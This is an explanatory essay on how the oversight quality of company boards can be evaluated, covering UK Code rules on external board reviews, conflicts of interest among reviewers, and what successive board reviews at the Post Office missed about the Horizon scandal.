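# Evaluating boards of directors: how the quality of their oversight can be assessed

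## What a board does and what it means to evaluate one

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for directing a company. It appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. In 1992 a British committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury defined corporate governance as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled", a definition that still appears in the introduction to the UK Corporate Governance Code (White & Case, 2024). The committee said that directors govern the company, while shareholders appoint the directors and auditors and satisfy themselves that a suitable governance structure is in place.

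Evaluating a board is hard because boards meet in private and publish little of what they discuss. *Evaluating boards* (Nordberg and Booth, 2019) traces the idea to a 1950 article in *Harvard Business Review* by Wilbur Blair, who explained how difficult it was to judge a board's quality and urged companies to try. Little seems to have come of it. Cadbury's committee considered recommending evaluations but did not. The Toronto Stock Exchange asked listed companies for self-assessments in 1994, and the New York Stock Exchange and the UK code took up the practice after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in the early 2000s. A large company's board may now assess itself every year and periodically pay an outsider to do so. Regulators examine the boards of banks, commercial firms sell governance ratings, and a public inquiry may examine a board's minutes after a disaster.

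### Oversight and management

Managers run the company day to day, and the board oversees them by learning what they are doing, questioning it and acting when something is wrong. The OECD, whose Principles of Corporate Governance many countries use as a benchmark, expects a board to guide strategy, review how the company manages risk, see that the accounts are sound, align executives' pay with the company's longer-term interests and replace executives when necessary.

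Some countries, such as Germany, have a two-tier system, in which a supervisory board of non-executives oversees a management board of executives. British and American companies have a single, or unitary, board on which both may sit. Executives on a unitary board are in part supervising themselves, so oversight falls mainly to the non-executive directors, part-time members who do not work in the company's management (US texts say "outside directors"). A chair leads the board, and a company secretary looks after its procedures and papers. Committees do the detailed work on audit, pay and appointments, though the whole board stays responsible for what they do.

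Non-executives both advise managers and discipline them, and these two jobs can conflict, as Nordberg and Booth point out in *Evaluating board effectiveness* (2017). American boards of the 1950s and 1960s mostly advised. In *Board 3.0* (2019), Gilson and Gordon describe them as part of the chief executive's team, made up of other executives, personal confidants and people from the company's bank or law firm. Then Penn Central, a blue-chip railway company whose board had been unaware of its troubles, went bankrupt, and other scandals followed. Over the next three decades investors, courts and regulators pushed companies towards what Gilson and Gordon call the monitoring board, on which nearly everyone except the chief executive is independent of management.

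### What part-time directors see

Independence did not solve the problem of information, and may have made it worse. Bankers and lawyers who worked with the company knew something of its business, whereas independent directors depend on management for most of what they learn. According to Gilson and Gordon, the typical board meets every two months, and managers largely shape its agenda and choose the material it reviews. To show the scale of the job, they cite JPMorgan Chase, which grew from 9,662 employees in 16 countries in 1976 to 252,539 in 60 countries by 2017, while its board shrank from 24 directors to about a dozen. Gilson and Gordon argue for a new kind of better-resourced director, so a bleak diagnosis supports their case. But the OECD, which has no such proposal to promote, also notes that non-executives do not typically have the same access to information as key managers.

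A non-executive director receives a pack of papers before each meeting and hears presentations from executives during it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that maintains the UK Code, sets out who should supply this information in its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024). The chief executive is responsible for seeing that management gives directors accurate, timely and clear information, and the company secretary, under the chair's direction, makes sure it reaches them. Directors can also ask for more information, visit sites, talk to staff and take independent advice at the company's expense, but to use these powers well they have to know what to look into. Gilson and Gordon observe that the main source of information that does not come through management is the share price, which reflects what analysts and investors have worked out. The price will not reflect a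 danger known only to a few engineers inside the company.

Some boards put little effort into oversight. A special committee found that Nissan's board meetings under Carlos Ghosn lasted 19 minutes on average, according to *Closing the Information Gap* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Counting the meetings and the directors present would not have revealed how short the meetings were.

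An evaluator who judges a board from its papers and minutes is relying on material that management selected, and will tend to miss the same things the board missed. The evaluator has to talk to people further down the company to find out what the directors never heard.

### What an evaluation can measure

Composition is the easiest thing to check. An outsider can count the independent directors, list their skills and note how long each has served. Procedure covers whether the board has the right committees, whether papers arrive in time, how often the board meets and whether directors attend. Companies publish much of this information.

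Behaviour in meetings is much harder to assess. The management scholars Forbes and Milliken proposed in 1999, in a model that Nordberg and Booth take as their starting point, that a board needs open disagreement to test the managers' view and enough cohesion to reach a decision. Cohesion helps up to a point, after which the board becomes too cosy to challenge anyone. Attendance figures don't show whether a board has too little cohesion or too much. An observer in the room might be able to tell, but directors may behave differently while someone is watching, and some of the lobbying that settles a question happens outside the meeting.

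Assessing a board's decisions is different from assessing its behaviour, because a lively and courteous discussion can still end in a bad decision. An assessor can take a past decision and ask what the directors knew, what alternatives they weighed and whether they acted on what they learned. Minutes help if the secretary recorded the reasons, but many failures of oversight are decisions that nobody made, which don't appear in the minutes.

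An evaluation can also look at results, such as profits, fines, accidents and whether the company survives. Results are what outsiders care about, but they also depend on luck and the work of thousands of employees. The law in many places already separates a decision from its outcome. The OECD recommends protecting directors from litigation over a decision they made diligently and in good faith, even if it turns out badly.

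The FRC suggests sixteen areas that a board review might cover, and nearly all concern composition, procedure or behaviour, such as the mix of skills, the timing of papers, the relationship between chair and chief executive, and the quality of discussion. One mentions key decisions, which the reviewer might "possibly" draw on. None is about results, so a reviewer could cover all sixteen without asking whether the board had missed anything. The FRC does say that the list is not exhaustive, and elsewhere it advises boards to look back at the merits of significant decisions.

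That could happen at a hypothetical ferry company where seven of the nine directors are independent and one of them is a retired naval architect. Attendance is close to perfect, directors receive their papers a week before each meeting, and a risk committee meets every quarter. An engineer reports that the fire pumps on two ships have failed repeated tests. The fleet manager orders parts and records the problem as being dealt with. The operations director includes it in a list of forty maintenance jobs, and the board's papers contain only one line on maintenance, in green, which reads "95% of planned maintenance complete". At the meeting, the directors question management hard for two hours about fuel costs and a late delivery from the shipyard, but nobody asks about the pumps.

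An evaluator who scored composition, procedure and behaviour would give this board high marks. The evaluator would also find no bad decision, because the question never came before the board, and if no fire broke out that year, the results would look fine too. The managers who buried the report are partly at fault, but learning what management is doing is the board's job, and these directors accepted a percentage without asking what the missing 5% contained. The weakness is in escalation, the process by which a warning passes from the staff who notice it up to those who can act on it. To detect it, an assessor would have to start from the engineer's report and trace how far up it went.

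### Improvement or assurance

People want two different things from a board evaluation, and much of the disagreement about its worth comes from confusing them. The Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries, described both in its *Review of the effectiveness of independent board evaluation* (2021), which the British government had requested. Some want an evaluation to help the board work better, while others want it to establish whether the board is effective and to give outsiders assurance, meaning an independent opinion they can rely on as they do on a financial audit. The Institute and most of those it consulted take the first view.

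Improvement depends on directors being candid with the reviewer, for example by saying that the chief executive bullies people or that half the board did not understand the last acquisition. They are less likely to say such things if their remarks may end up in the annual report or in court. Nordberg and Booth cite a warning to American boards that opposing lawyers might obtain their evaluation documents. Directors report that candour is difficult even in private. Some interviewed in New Zealand saw judgement by their peers as a threat to the board's cohesion, and evaluations are sometimes used to ease a director out.

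Assurance needs almost the opposite conditions, because an outsider can rely on a verdict only if the assessor was free to reach an unwelcome one and the outsider can read it. If the chair picks a reviewer who hopes to be hired again, and the report stays in the boardroom, the review may be very useful to the board but gives shareholders little basis for judging the board's oversight.

Bringing in an outside reviewer therefore does not by itself turn an evaluation meant for improvement into one that provides assurance. In *Board Evaluations*, Minichilli, Gabrielsson and Huse (2007) distinguish four systems by who evaluates the board and who the evaluation is for. A board can evaluate itself for its own use ("board-to-board") or for publication ("board-to-market"), and outsiders can evaluate it for the board's use ("market-to-board") or for other outsiders ("market-to-market"). An external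 review that the board pays for and keeps private is market-to-board, while a commercial rating is market-to-market. They argue that no one system is best and that problems arise when the system does not suit the evaluation's purpose.

Nordberg and Booth doubt that any single formula can serve both purposes, though they suggest that boards might publish part of the data and keep the rest private. Regulators have another way around the problem, since they can demand documents and interviews by law and so rely less on goodwill.

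There is little evidence that evaluation improves oversight specifically. Nordberg and Booth report a study of 160 directors in Canada, Spain and Singapore, in which regular evaluations were associated with more effort by directors to provide resources to the company and more trust in the chief executive. The researchers found no clear link between evaluations and monitoring, and more trust in the chief executive does not necessarily improve oversight.

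### Terms for judging an assessment

A method of evaluating boards is reliable if two competent assessors who examine the same board separately reach the same verdict. A reliable method may still be useless. For example, any two people will agree on the number of independent directors, whether or not that number indicates how well the board oversees the company.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. To test it, researchers need scores recorded before the outcomes, both for boards that later failed and for boards that did not. Few such tests exist for most methods, and they are harder to run when the type of failure almost never happens. Nordberg and Booth write that nobody knows how well even a measure as common as attendance indicates effectiveness.

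The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a reader's belief that a board is good. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the board is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the board is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers call 95% of good boards effective, but also 90% of weak ones. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a reader who gave the board a 50% chance of being good should raise that to about 51% after a favourable verdict. An unfavourable verdict is stronger evidence. Reviewers give it to 5% of good boards and 10% of weak ones, so the ratio is one half and the reader should drop from 50% to about 33%. A favourable verdict is useful evidence only if weak boards seldom receive it. If reviewers called only 30% of weak boards effective, the ratio would be above 3 and the verdict would raise the reader's estimate from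 50% to about 76%.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. After a fire on one of the ferries, the engineer's report would look like an obvious warning. In the spring it was one of forty items, and some of the others may have looked just as bad. An investigator can allow for this by asking what else the directors had to deal with, and whether boards that had no accident handled similar reports any better. Hindsight can also make poor oversight look good, because a board that ignored its pumps and had no fire will seem to have judged the risk correctly.

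Minichilli and colleagues advise anyone designing an evaluation to know ["who is doing what for whom and how"](). Someone reading a finished evaluation can ask who chose the assessor, who paid, and whether the assessor had access to a questionnaire, the board's papers, a live meeting or the staff below the board. They can also ask what the assessor concluded, whether that conclusion was specific enough to be proved wrong, and what others later found out about the same board over the same period.

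## External board reviews under the UK Corporate Governance Code

Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, the FRC expects the country's largest listed companies to have an outsider review their board at least once every three years. A 2012 study of national codes found that only Britain specifically recommended such reviews. By 2020 more than 15 countries did, as Booth and Nordberg reported in *Self or other* (2020). Britain therefore has the longest record by which to judge external reviews.

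### How the rule developed

In 2003 Derek Higgs, who led a government-sponsored review of non-executive directors, recommended that every board evaluate itself, its committees and its individual members once a year. He said outsiders "can bring objectivity" to the evaluation. The FRC put the annual evaluation into the Code that year but left out the use of outsiders. Booth and Nordberg describe companies' early response as rather tentative.

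In 2010, after the banking crisis of 2007–2009, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) added a provision on external reviews to the Code. It expected companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, to hold an external review at least every three years and to disclose any other connection they had with the reviewer. The provision works on a comply-or-explain basis, so a company can skip the review if it publishes its reasons.

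Concerns remained that some reviews were cursory and that companies revealed little about them. In 2018 the FRC responded by asking companies to also disclose how much contact the reviewer had with directors and what the board did in response to the review.

The 2024 edition of the Code changed the term "board evaluation" to "board performance review", according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*. The Chartered Governance Institute had proposed the new term in 2021, because "evaluation" implied an objective standard for judging all boards and encouraged people to treat reviews as assurance. One of the Code's principles still begins "Annual evaluation of the board".

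In a more substantive change, the 2024 Code states that the chair "should commission" an external review, rather than "should consider having" one, as in the 2018 Code (White & Case, *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance*, 2024). FTSE 350 companies were already expected to have one every three years, so the firmer wording matters mostly to smaller listed companies.

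### The current provisions

The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024) applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. Provision 21 calls for a "formal and rigorous" review every year, which should cover the chair and each director as well as the board and its committees. The chair should also commission a "regular externally facilitated board performance review", which in FTSE 350 companies "should happen at least every three years". The company has to name the external reviewer in its annual report and disclose any other connection the reviewer has with the company or individual directors.

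Under Provision 22, the chair should act on the results by "recognising the strengths and addressing any weaknesses of the board". Under Provision 23, the annual report should describe how the company conducted the review, how much contact any outside reviewer had with directors and what form it took. It should also give the review's outcomes, what the board did about them and any effect on the board's future composition.

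A company can meet these provisions without publishing the reviewer's report or overall opinion. The disclosure about the reviewer's contact covers only directors, so readers may not learn whether the reviewer spoke to anyone below the board. The ferry company described earlier could meet every provision even if the reviewer never met the engineer who reported the fire pumps.

### The steps of a review

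Companies most often find a reviewer by word of mouth, according to a 2018 survey for a parliamentary group on corporate governance. Reviewers and investors told the Chartered Governance Institute that they see it as a warning sign when a company considers only one bidder or leaves the choice to one person. The Institute's *Principles of Good Practice* (2023) recommends giving the decision to the nomination committee, which handles board appointments. The chair of the board may still control the choice, because the chair can also lead the nomination committee and under the Code has to step aside only when the committee is choosing the next chair. The Institute's *Reporting on board performance reviews* therefore advises companies to disclose who chose the reviewer and whether there was a tender.

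The two sides then agree in writing on the scope, the fee, the reviewer's access to people and papers, and how the board will receive the report. They should also name someone, normally an independent director, whom the reviewer can complain to about how the company is managing the process. The Institute had heard of clients who limited a reviewer's access to individual directors, and of others who asked for changes to the findings.

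Next, the reviewer gathers evidence. The Chartered Governance Institute's *How to improve board performance* describes a typical sequence that includes reading a year of board papers, watching board and committee meetings, sending directors a questionnaire, interviewing them face to face and surveying major stakeholders. Many reviews are less extensive.

Questionnaires are the weakest of these sources, judging by the annual self-evaluations that Booth and Nordberg studied at five companies. Directors rated their board on a scale from one to three, gave most questions the top mark and never gave the lowest. One director said the form required so little justification that nobody had to reveal a deficiency.

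Interviews reveal more than questionnaires. Directors generally told Booth and Nordberg that they would be more open with an outsider than on a questionnaire, provided they trusted the outsider to be discreet. One thought an outsider was especially useful when a single person dominates the board. But others said they would take a serious problem straight to the chair or the board rather than involve a third party, so a reviewer may hear least about the most serious problems.

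In the reviews these directors had experienced, the reviewer watched only one meeting. One director recalled colleagues who felt they had to speak "because they were being marked", and another described a chair who briefed the board on what to expect just before the reviewer came in. Reviewers can also misread what they see. One went to a board dinner and reported that the directors seemed too friendly. This annoyed a director, who saw no reason why people who argue in a meeting should not be civil over a meal.

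The reviewer presents a first draft to the chair and then the full report to the board. This lets the chair correct mistakes, but also dispute any criticism of the chair before the board sees the full report. The company then writes a summary for its annual report. A few reviewers told the Institute they felt companies had sometimes represented their views inaccurately. The Institute advises companies to agree the wording with the reviewer. If a company insists on a misleading statement, the reviewer's last step under the Institute's 2021 draft code is to send the client a formal letter of concern, which shareholders would not see.

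### Procedure, behaviour and price

External reviews can differ widely in what they examine. A procedural review checks committees, papers and terms of reference against the Code. In a behavioural review, the reviewer tries to establish whether directors challenge the chief executive, whether one person dominates and whether people hold back their views. In 2018 the FRC found that 79 of the FTSE 100 (the hundred largest companies) commented on their evaluation method, and 45 of those claimed a more in-depth exercise. Among the next 250 companies, a small majority favoured questionnaires.

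Booth and Nordberg's interviews give some support to behavioural reviews. In the self-evaluations they followed, no director raised problems with relationships or board culture, even in open discussion afterwards, whereas external reviewers were alert to these. A behavioural review can therefore reveal more, but it can also be less reliable because its findings depend heavily on the reviewer's judgement. Two competent reviewers will agree on whether the papers arrived late, for example, but may well disagree about how to interpret a friendly dinner.

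It also costs more, because someone has to spend days interviewing. Figures on fees are scarce. Kieran Moynihan, whose firm Board Excellence sells reviews, puts the price for a FTSE company at £50,000 to £100,000 in *Board Effectiveness Reviews*, an undated article from the Institute of Directors. A director interviewed by Booth and Nordberg gave a figure of £10,000 to £15,000 every three years, and said some investors resented paying even that when they were happy with the board. The lower fee probably doesn't buy much observation. Moynihan says some reviewers do not interview the board at all.

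### The Institute's findings

The government asked for the 2021 review after institutional investors and others complained that external board reviews varied in thoroughness and suggested minimum standards. In annual reports published in 2019, 38% of FTSE 350 companies reported an external review in the previous year. The figure would be about a third if every company kept to a three-year cycle, so the Chartered Governance Institute inferred nearly full compliance. Across Europe, only 37.5% of listed companies had any external review in three years.

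The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) again checked compliance, using a random sample of 100 companies, large and small, that still reported under the 2018 Code. Eight of them departed from the provision on external reviews, a modest rise. One explained, in the FRC's paraphrase, that an anonymous questionnaire was enough to produce honest feedback. The FRC considered another company's explanation more robust. That company's external review had been due in 2021, but it had postponed the review each year because of changes on the board, and had used internal evaluations with a third-party survey for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The explanation was clear, though the review was three years late. The FRC was assessing the quality of the explanation, and under comply or explain a company that explains itself well can go without an external review indefinitely.

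The market is small and concentrated. FTSE 350 companies used 32 reviewers in the year covered by 2020 annual reports, down from 51 in 2012, and the Institute suggested that some of the less qualified might have dropped out. Two organisations carried out 40% of the reviews, and one of them did more than a quarter. If each company has a review every three years, that firm reviews around 30 boards a year. If Moynihan's fees are typical, FTSE 350 reviews bring in perhaps £6 million to £12 million a year in total.

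In the 2018 parliamentary survey, 85% of responding companies were satisfied with their most recent external review. But the reviewers were judging these companies' own boards, and the companies may be as pleased with a flattering review as with a useful one.

Outsiders have less information about these evaluations. In 2020, 51% of FTSE 350 companies gave a good or detailed account of how they carried out their evaluation, up from 41% in 2018. Only 46% outlined its outputs and the actions that followed, slightly fewer than in 2018, despite the wider disclosure provision.

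The Institute said plainly that readers should infer little from a review. It stated that companies do not employ reviewers to provide assurance about a board's present or future effectiveness, and that it is not a reviewer's job to rate or rank boards. Readers cannot judge a review by its method either, because the Institute knew of no evidence that any particular method indicates a good review. It thought even fuller reporting would only help readers spot reviews with an obvious gap in scope or process.

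It nevertheless concluded that the evidence did not suggest a widespread market failure, and recommended voluntary measures. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because if nobody can tell good reviews from bad ones, a market full of bad ones would look much like a healthy one, with high compliance and satisfied clients. The Institute also had a stake in the conclusion, since it ran a board review business until the end of 2023, according to a biography of its former chief executive published by London Business School (2024).

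### Whom the reviewer has to please

A reviewer who criticises the chair is criticising the person who commissioned the work. Moynihan says his firm has often lost business by being frank. In the IoD article, he says reviewers are tempted to hold back mainly because they hope to be recommended to another company's chair, and less because they want the next review at the same company. He guesses that about 95% of chairs would say they wanted a searching review, and that fewer would say so after reading one. Moynihan competes with the firms he accuses of avoiding difficult subjects, and the IoD also sells reviews, so both stand to gain if companies lose trust in other reviewers.

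The Chartered Governance Institute's report was much more favourable to the industry but recorded similar worries. The institute heard that chairs who sit on several boards often use the same reviewer for each. It could not tell whether they choose the reviewer for being rigorous or for being lenient, and it found no reliable data on how often companies reappoint reviewers.

Some reviewers also sell other services to the same clients. A firm might review a board leniently to protect a larger contract, or report problems that it can then offer to solve. Headhunters, who would profit from a finding that the board needs new members, now rarely review FTSE boards because they and their clients have chosen to avoid the conflict. The Institute proposed a voluntary ban on all services not directly related to the review. Many respondents objected that this could prevent useful follow-up work, and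 some investors were more concerned about reviewers using cheap reviews to win bigger contracts. The Institute settled for disclosure, including whether the review fee exceeds what the company pays the reviewer for other work. It also recommended that no reviewer stay with a client for more than six years, or about two full reviews.

Reviewers and companies have a serious counterargument, that reviews need candour. One director in Booth and Nordberg's study said that people would stop speaking openly at any hint of indiscretion. Many of those the Institute consulted also feared that a review meant to provide assurance would become a backward-looking compliance check.

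The reply is convincing about interviews but is a much weaker defence of the rest of the arrangement. A company can protect what each director said and still publish the weaknesses that the board agreed to fix, and directors can be candid without the chair choosing the reviewer. Shareholders vote to confirm the financial auditor, and the government raised the possibility of giving them a role in appointing board reviewers too. The Institute found little support for the idea, even among investors. Most investors preferred to press boards directly and, in extreme cases, to vote against directors.

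### The reviewers' code and accreditation

The Institute's main remedy was a voluntary code for reviewers. The Institute set no minimum qualifications and prescribed no method because it feared discouraging new approaches. Reviewers who sign up commit to publishing how they normally work, what other services they sell, how they handle conflicts and how long they stay with a client. They should turn down a job if the client will not agree to a scope that allows a fair assessment, and be willing to withdraw if asked to do something unethical. Mondaq reported that a second edition in 2023 expanded the guidance on conflicts of interest between reviewers and board members.

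External board reviews remain confidential as a rule. Under the current Chartered Governance Institute's *Code of Practice for board reviewers*, a reviewer may break confidentiality on discovering unlawful practices or when a regulator or court demands information. The new edition adds an exception that depends on what the reviewer believes is appropriate. A reviewer who merely thinks the board is weak would ordinarily tell only the board.

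The Chartered Governance Institute had suggested that the government own the code or find another body to do so, with a public register of signatories, but the Institute ended up running the scheme itself. It announced that it would accredit reviewers from September 2023, according to IAS Plus' *CGIUKI publishes Code of Practice to support effective board performance reviews*. Applicants submit information about their work and pay a £250 assessment fee, and the Institute may call them to a panel interview.

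The IoD counted only 16 accredited firms. That is half the number of reviewers that FTSE 350 companies used in a single year, though some accredited firms work mainly for other kinds of client. The IoD also called for the scheme to be policed and for firms to lose their accreditation if they fall below a minimum standard.

Accredited firms also offer different services. In the Chartered Governance Institute's *Directory of accreditation*, Indigo describes reviews by two people, with a third senior colleague to challenge the draft. Conseo, which the Institute's former review team set up, offers help with a board's own review "rather than a conventional external 'evaluation'". Both approaches may be useful, but a shareholder who reads that the reviewer was accredited cannot tell which one the board received. The Institute's *Board Performance Review* page presents accreditation as reassurance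 about suppliers' quality. But the Institute itself found that no method is known to indicate quality, so accreditation is better evidence that a firm has accepted certain rules of conduct than that its reviews detect weak boards.

### Whether reviews improve boards

Booth and Nordberg searched the research literature in 2020 and found no study that compared the benefits and drawbacks of external reviews with those of self-evaluations. The nearest thing to evidence on outcomes was a 2008 survey by Dulewicz and Herbert of 29 company secretaries at FTSE 350 companies. Evaluations had contributed to a director's resignation in nearly a third of cases and had influenced new appointments more often. But the survey predates the rule on external reviews, and a resignation improves a board only if the right director leaves.

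Booth and Nordberg studied attitudes to external reviews by interviewing 17 directors, drawn mainly from the lead researcher's contacts, who between them had held 50 directorships at listed companies. Eight had been through a total of 20 external reviews, few of which were at FTSE 350 companies. Most of the directors accepted the principle of external review, and those with and without experience of it valued its results above those of self-evaluation. Some of the reasons had little to do with the reviewer's insight. A board takes a formal report more seriously, and it wants something in return for advice it has paid for. One director said that the prospect of an outsider's visit had prompted the board to ask whether it could stand up to scrutiny, so some of the benefit may come before the review begins. Another concluded that "it really didn't help", having received a few comments but no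 concrete suggestions.

Researchers could use the three-year rule to test whether external reviews improve oversight. The rule applies to the FTSE 350 but not to slightly smaller companies, so they could compare boards on either side of that boundary, before and after 2010. The comparison would be imperfect because other provisions change at the same boundary (a smaller company may have two members on its audit committee instead of three), and because failures of oversight are rare enough that the sample might not show a difference. It would still be more informative than asking clients whether they were satisfied with their reviews.

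Critics of reviews mostly point to individual failures. The Irish Times noted in *Could do better* that Wirecard, a German payments company, and Carillion, a British contractor, both published favourable assessments of their boards in their last annual reports before collapsing. Such cases show that a weak board can get a good report. To calculate a likelihood ratio, one would also need to know how often reviewers praise good boards and how many weak boards they criticise in private reports.

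## What board reviews said at the Post Office and Carillion

Board reviews are normally confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare what a reviewer wrote with what the directors were doing at the time. The Post Office is an exception, because a public inquiry has published thousands of its internal papers and the company has released its board reviews from 2013 onwards.

The British government owns the Post Office, and self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system with faults that could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them itself, rather than through state prosecutors. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data. The High Court ruled against the Post Office in 2019, and the Court of Appeal quashed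 39 convictions in April 2021.

### Summer 2013

The Post Office separated from Royal Mail in 2012 and appointed most of its non-executive directors that year. Under pressure from MPs and journalists, its managers hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to investigate complaints about Horizon. Alice Perkins, the chair, carried out the new board's first full evaluation in the summer of 2013, when Second Sight was about to report. Perkins's *Board Effectiveness Review* (2013) gives the dates of her evaluation. The rest of this account comes from *Reflections on a Selection of Evidence Before the Inquiry* (2024) by Dawson and Steward, two governance experts instructed by the inquiry.

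- 20 June: Perkins began interviewing the other directors and the company secretary, one at a time.
- 1 July: On a conference call about strategy, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, told the directors without warning that Second Sight was about to report. She said it had found no systemic faults. The minutes record two actions, which were to press Second Sight for changes to the report and to prepare a response to any inaccuracies.
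- 3 July: Perkins finished her interviews. On the same day the company's outside lawyers warned its general counsel, Susan Crichton, that an expert witness in its prosecutions was unsafe.
- 8 July: Second Sight published its interim report, and the directors received it.
- 10 July: Perkins completed her evaluation, which described the board as "operating very well (8 out of 10)".
- 16 July: The board met to discuss Second Sight's findings.

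Perkins spoke to five non-executives, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, the chief financial officer and the company secretary. Vennells passed on the views of other senior managers. No subpostmasters or employees below senior management took part. The interview guide had eleven headings, one of which covered risk, compliance and financial monitoring.

The directors wanted crisper papers and more work on risk, listed IT among the skills the board lacked, and thought the board had been "quite kind" to the business. But most of the report is warm. Directors called the board vibrant and well balanced, and one comment was that working together was fun. The report does not mention Horizon or Second Sight.

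Evidence heard by the inquiry casts doubt on some of the praise. Perkins reported that everyone was satisfied with the non-executives' induction. But according to Dawson and Steward, some of those non-executives did not know that the Post Office brought its own prosecutions, because nobody had mentioned it during their induction.

Perkins also recorded with approval that the board "has stopped diving into the detail". Dawson and Steward concluded that the directors failed in their governance by treating everything about Horizon as an operational matter for managers, even when there were signs of serious risk, but the evaluation had counted this habit as progress.

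The non-executives were annoyed after the call on 1 July because they had received no paper and no notice. Dawson and Steward suggest a board evaluation as one place to discuss what directors are told and when. Two days of interviews remained after the call. In the report, Perkins asks for papers to arrive in good time but does not mention the call.

### The meeting of 16 July

Second Sight's interim report ran to eight pages plus appendices. Second Sight had so far found no system-wide problem with the software, and Vennells stressed this to the board. It had also found two defects that affected 76 branches, and that the Post Office's investigators tended to pursue missing money without first establishing why it was missing. Many subpostmasters told Second Sight that the Post Office was defensive and unsympathetic.

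The directors had other warnings. In an email in early July, Vennells had told them that attempts to reopen past prosecutions were one of the main reputational and potentially financial risks. Crichton's paper for the meeting listed concerns others had raised, including that some convictions might be unsafe. An annex explained that outside lawyers had advised a review of past criminal cases. Crichton asked the board to decide whether its audit and risk committee should consider the company's role as a prosecutor.

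Before the meeting the non-executives had breakfast with Perkins and complained about how Crichton had managed Second Sight. Perkins then left Crichton waiting outside the boardroom, so the directors discussed the paper without its author, who was also the company's most senior lawyer. The minutes show that they worried about claims for wrongful prosecution and asked whether Crichton was implicated. They asked for a post-mortem on how the company had awarded and managed Second Sight's contract, to be led by someone Vennells would choose, and for a check on the insurance. Nobody is on record as asking whether the prosecutions had been wrongful, and the minutes contain no answer to Crichton's question about the committee.

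The chair of the audit and risk committee met Crichton afterwards, and the committee discussed prosecutions that November. By then Horizon was at the top of the committee's list of key risks, but the risk was listed as "allegations relating to the integrity of the Horizon system". Managers described the danger as people believing the allegations.

Dawson and Steward judged that the board's handling of the item "did not meet the standards normally expected of a well-run board". They thought the directors had some of the relevant information and could have found more by asking. But two directors told the inquiry that they often gave managers a hard time, and the minutes of 16 July contain plenty of criticism. Perkins may have been right to call them challenging. They challenged the cost and management of the investigation, much as the directors of the imaginary ferry company questioned fuel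 costs but never asked about the pumps.

Dawson and Steward wrote in 2024, when the outcome was known, and hindsight may have made them more critical. They also chose their own case studies and relied on minutes, which leave things out. But their main criticism needs little hindsight, because the warnings were in papers the directors already had. Their criticism is expert opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. The first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, deals with the human impact and compensation.

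Even very good questioning of directors would have missed some of the evidence. In another of their case studies, the Post Office settled a dispute in 2004 with a subpostmaster, Mrs Wolstenholme, in which an expert's review had raised problems with Horizon. The chief operating officer did not take the settlement to the board. Crichton's 2013 board paper also did not mention the lawyers' warning about the expert witness.

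### Later reviews at the Post Office

Perkins evaluated the board again in early 2015 by the same method, interviewing every director and the company secretary and taking some comments from senior managers. The consensus was that the board was still improving and was doing "pretty well" at addressing the right issues. One director complained that the board's papers were about four times as long as those of other boards. Several saw a danger of getting drawn into too much detail, and a couple wondered whether the board had become too risk-averse. The evaluation again did not mention Horizon, twenty months after Second Sight's interim report.

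The consultancy Lintstock carried out the first external review on record, using a questionnaire in late 2016. The Post Office has published the results alongside Perkins's evaluations. Directors rated the board's understanding of subpostmasters at 3.2 out of 5, lower than its understanding of government, customers or employees. About half of them thought the board's approach to risk was too high-level. The company then proposed four actions, on business performance, the mail market, IT strategy and internal audit, but none on subpostmasters.

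Later questionnaires also pointed to a weakness in how far the board reviewed its past decisions. This received the lowest score in 2018, 3.0 out of 5, and the score had fallen to 2.6 by 2020. The low scores were consistent with the position of a company that was fighting its subpostmasters in court over its past conduct. The response in 2018 was to encourage directors to suggest decisions to review. The scores could have prompted someone to ask which past decisions the board was avoiding, but the averages could not identify them.

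The fullest external review came in 2021, after the High Court had ruled and the scandal was public. Independent Audit's *Review of the effectiveness of the Board and Committees* (2021) was based on interviews with 17 people, including every director, the head of internal audit, the external auditor and a government official. The consultants also read board papers and watched one meeting each of the board and three of its committees. A colleague who had not worked on the review checked the report. The review was thorough by the standards of the market described in the previous section.

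The review had a very large gap, because the consultants did not assess how well the board was handling the Horizon litigation or compensation, and did not attend discussions or read papers about either. They described the review as forward-looking. Yet the litigation took up much of the directors' time, and with the company's other troubles it had led to more than 60 board and committee meetings in 2020. The consultants called the board's focus on the historical cases "fully appropriate", although they had not evaluated that work. They also suggested that two subpostmasters who were about to join the board might be less involved in separate meetings about the litigation, so they could concentrate on changing the culture.

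Independent Audit was favourable overall on the matters it did examine, finding the chair effective, the meetings well run and the executives open to challenge. It criticised the audit and risk committee for spending its time on definitions and categories of risk instead of asking whether controls were working. At the meeting the consultants watched, the committee discussed IT controls only briefly, even though the subject had not been on its agenda for some time. This may be the most useful observation in the report, because evidence from the Post Office's computer system had helped send innocent people to prison, but it appears near the end.

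In the Post Office board's own questionnaire for 2022/23, every section averaged above 3, or "good/at the required standard". A year later, however, Grant Thornton's *Independent Board Effectiveness review* (2024) judged the board to be "of limited effectiveness at this time". The accountancy firm described low trust, a division between executives and non-executives, and a perception that a smaller group was taking decisions outside formal meetings. Directors and senior managers had also completed a survey that allowed comparison with other companies. The board scored 77% on trust and team identity, against a benchmark of 91%, and the executives alone gave it about 55%.

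Grant Thornton interviewed two company secretaries and every board member except the chief financial officer, who was on long-term absence. It worked quickly because a new interim chair was about to arrive. It observed one board meeting, on 25 March 2024, and drew on a remuneration committee meeting it had observed the previous November. It did not examine how the board oversaw compensation for subpostmasters. It said that the review was not an audit and that it had done little to verify what people told it.

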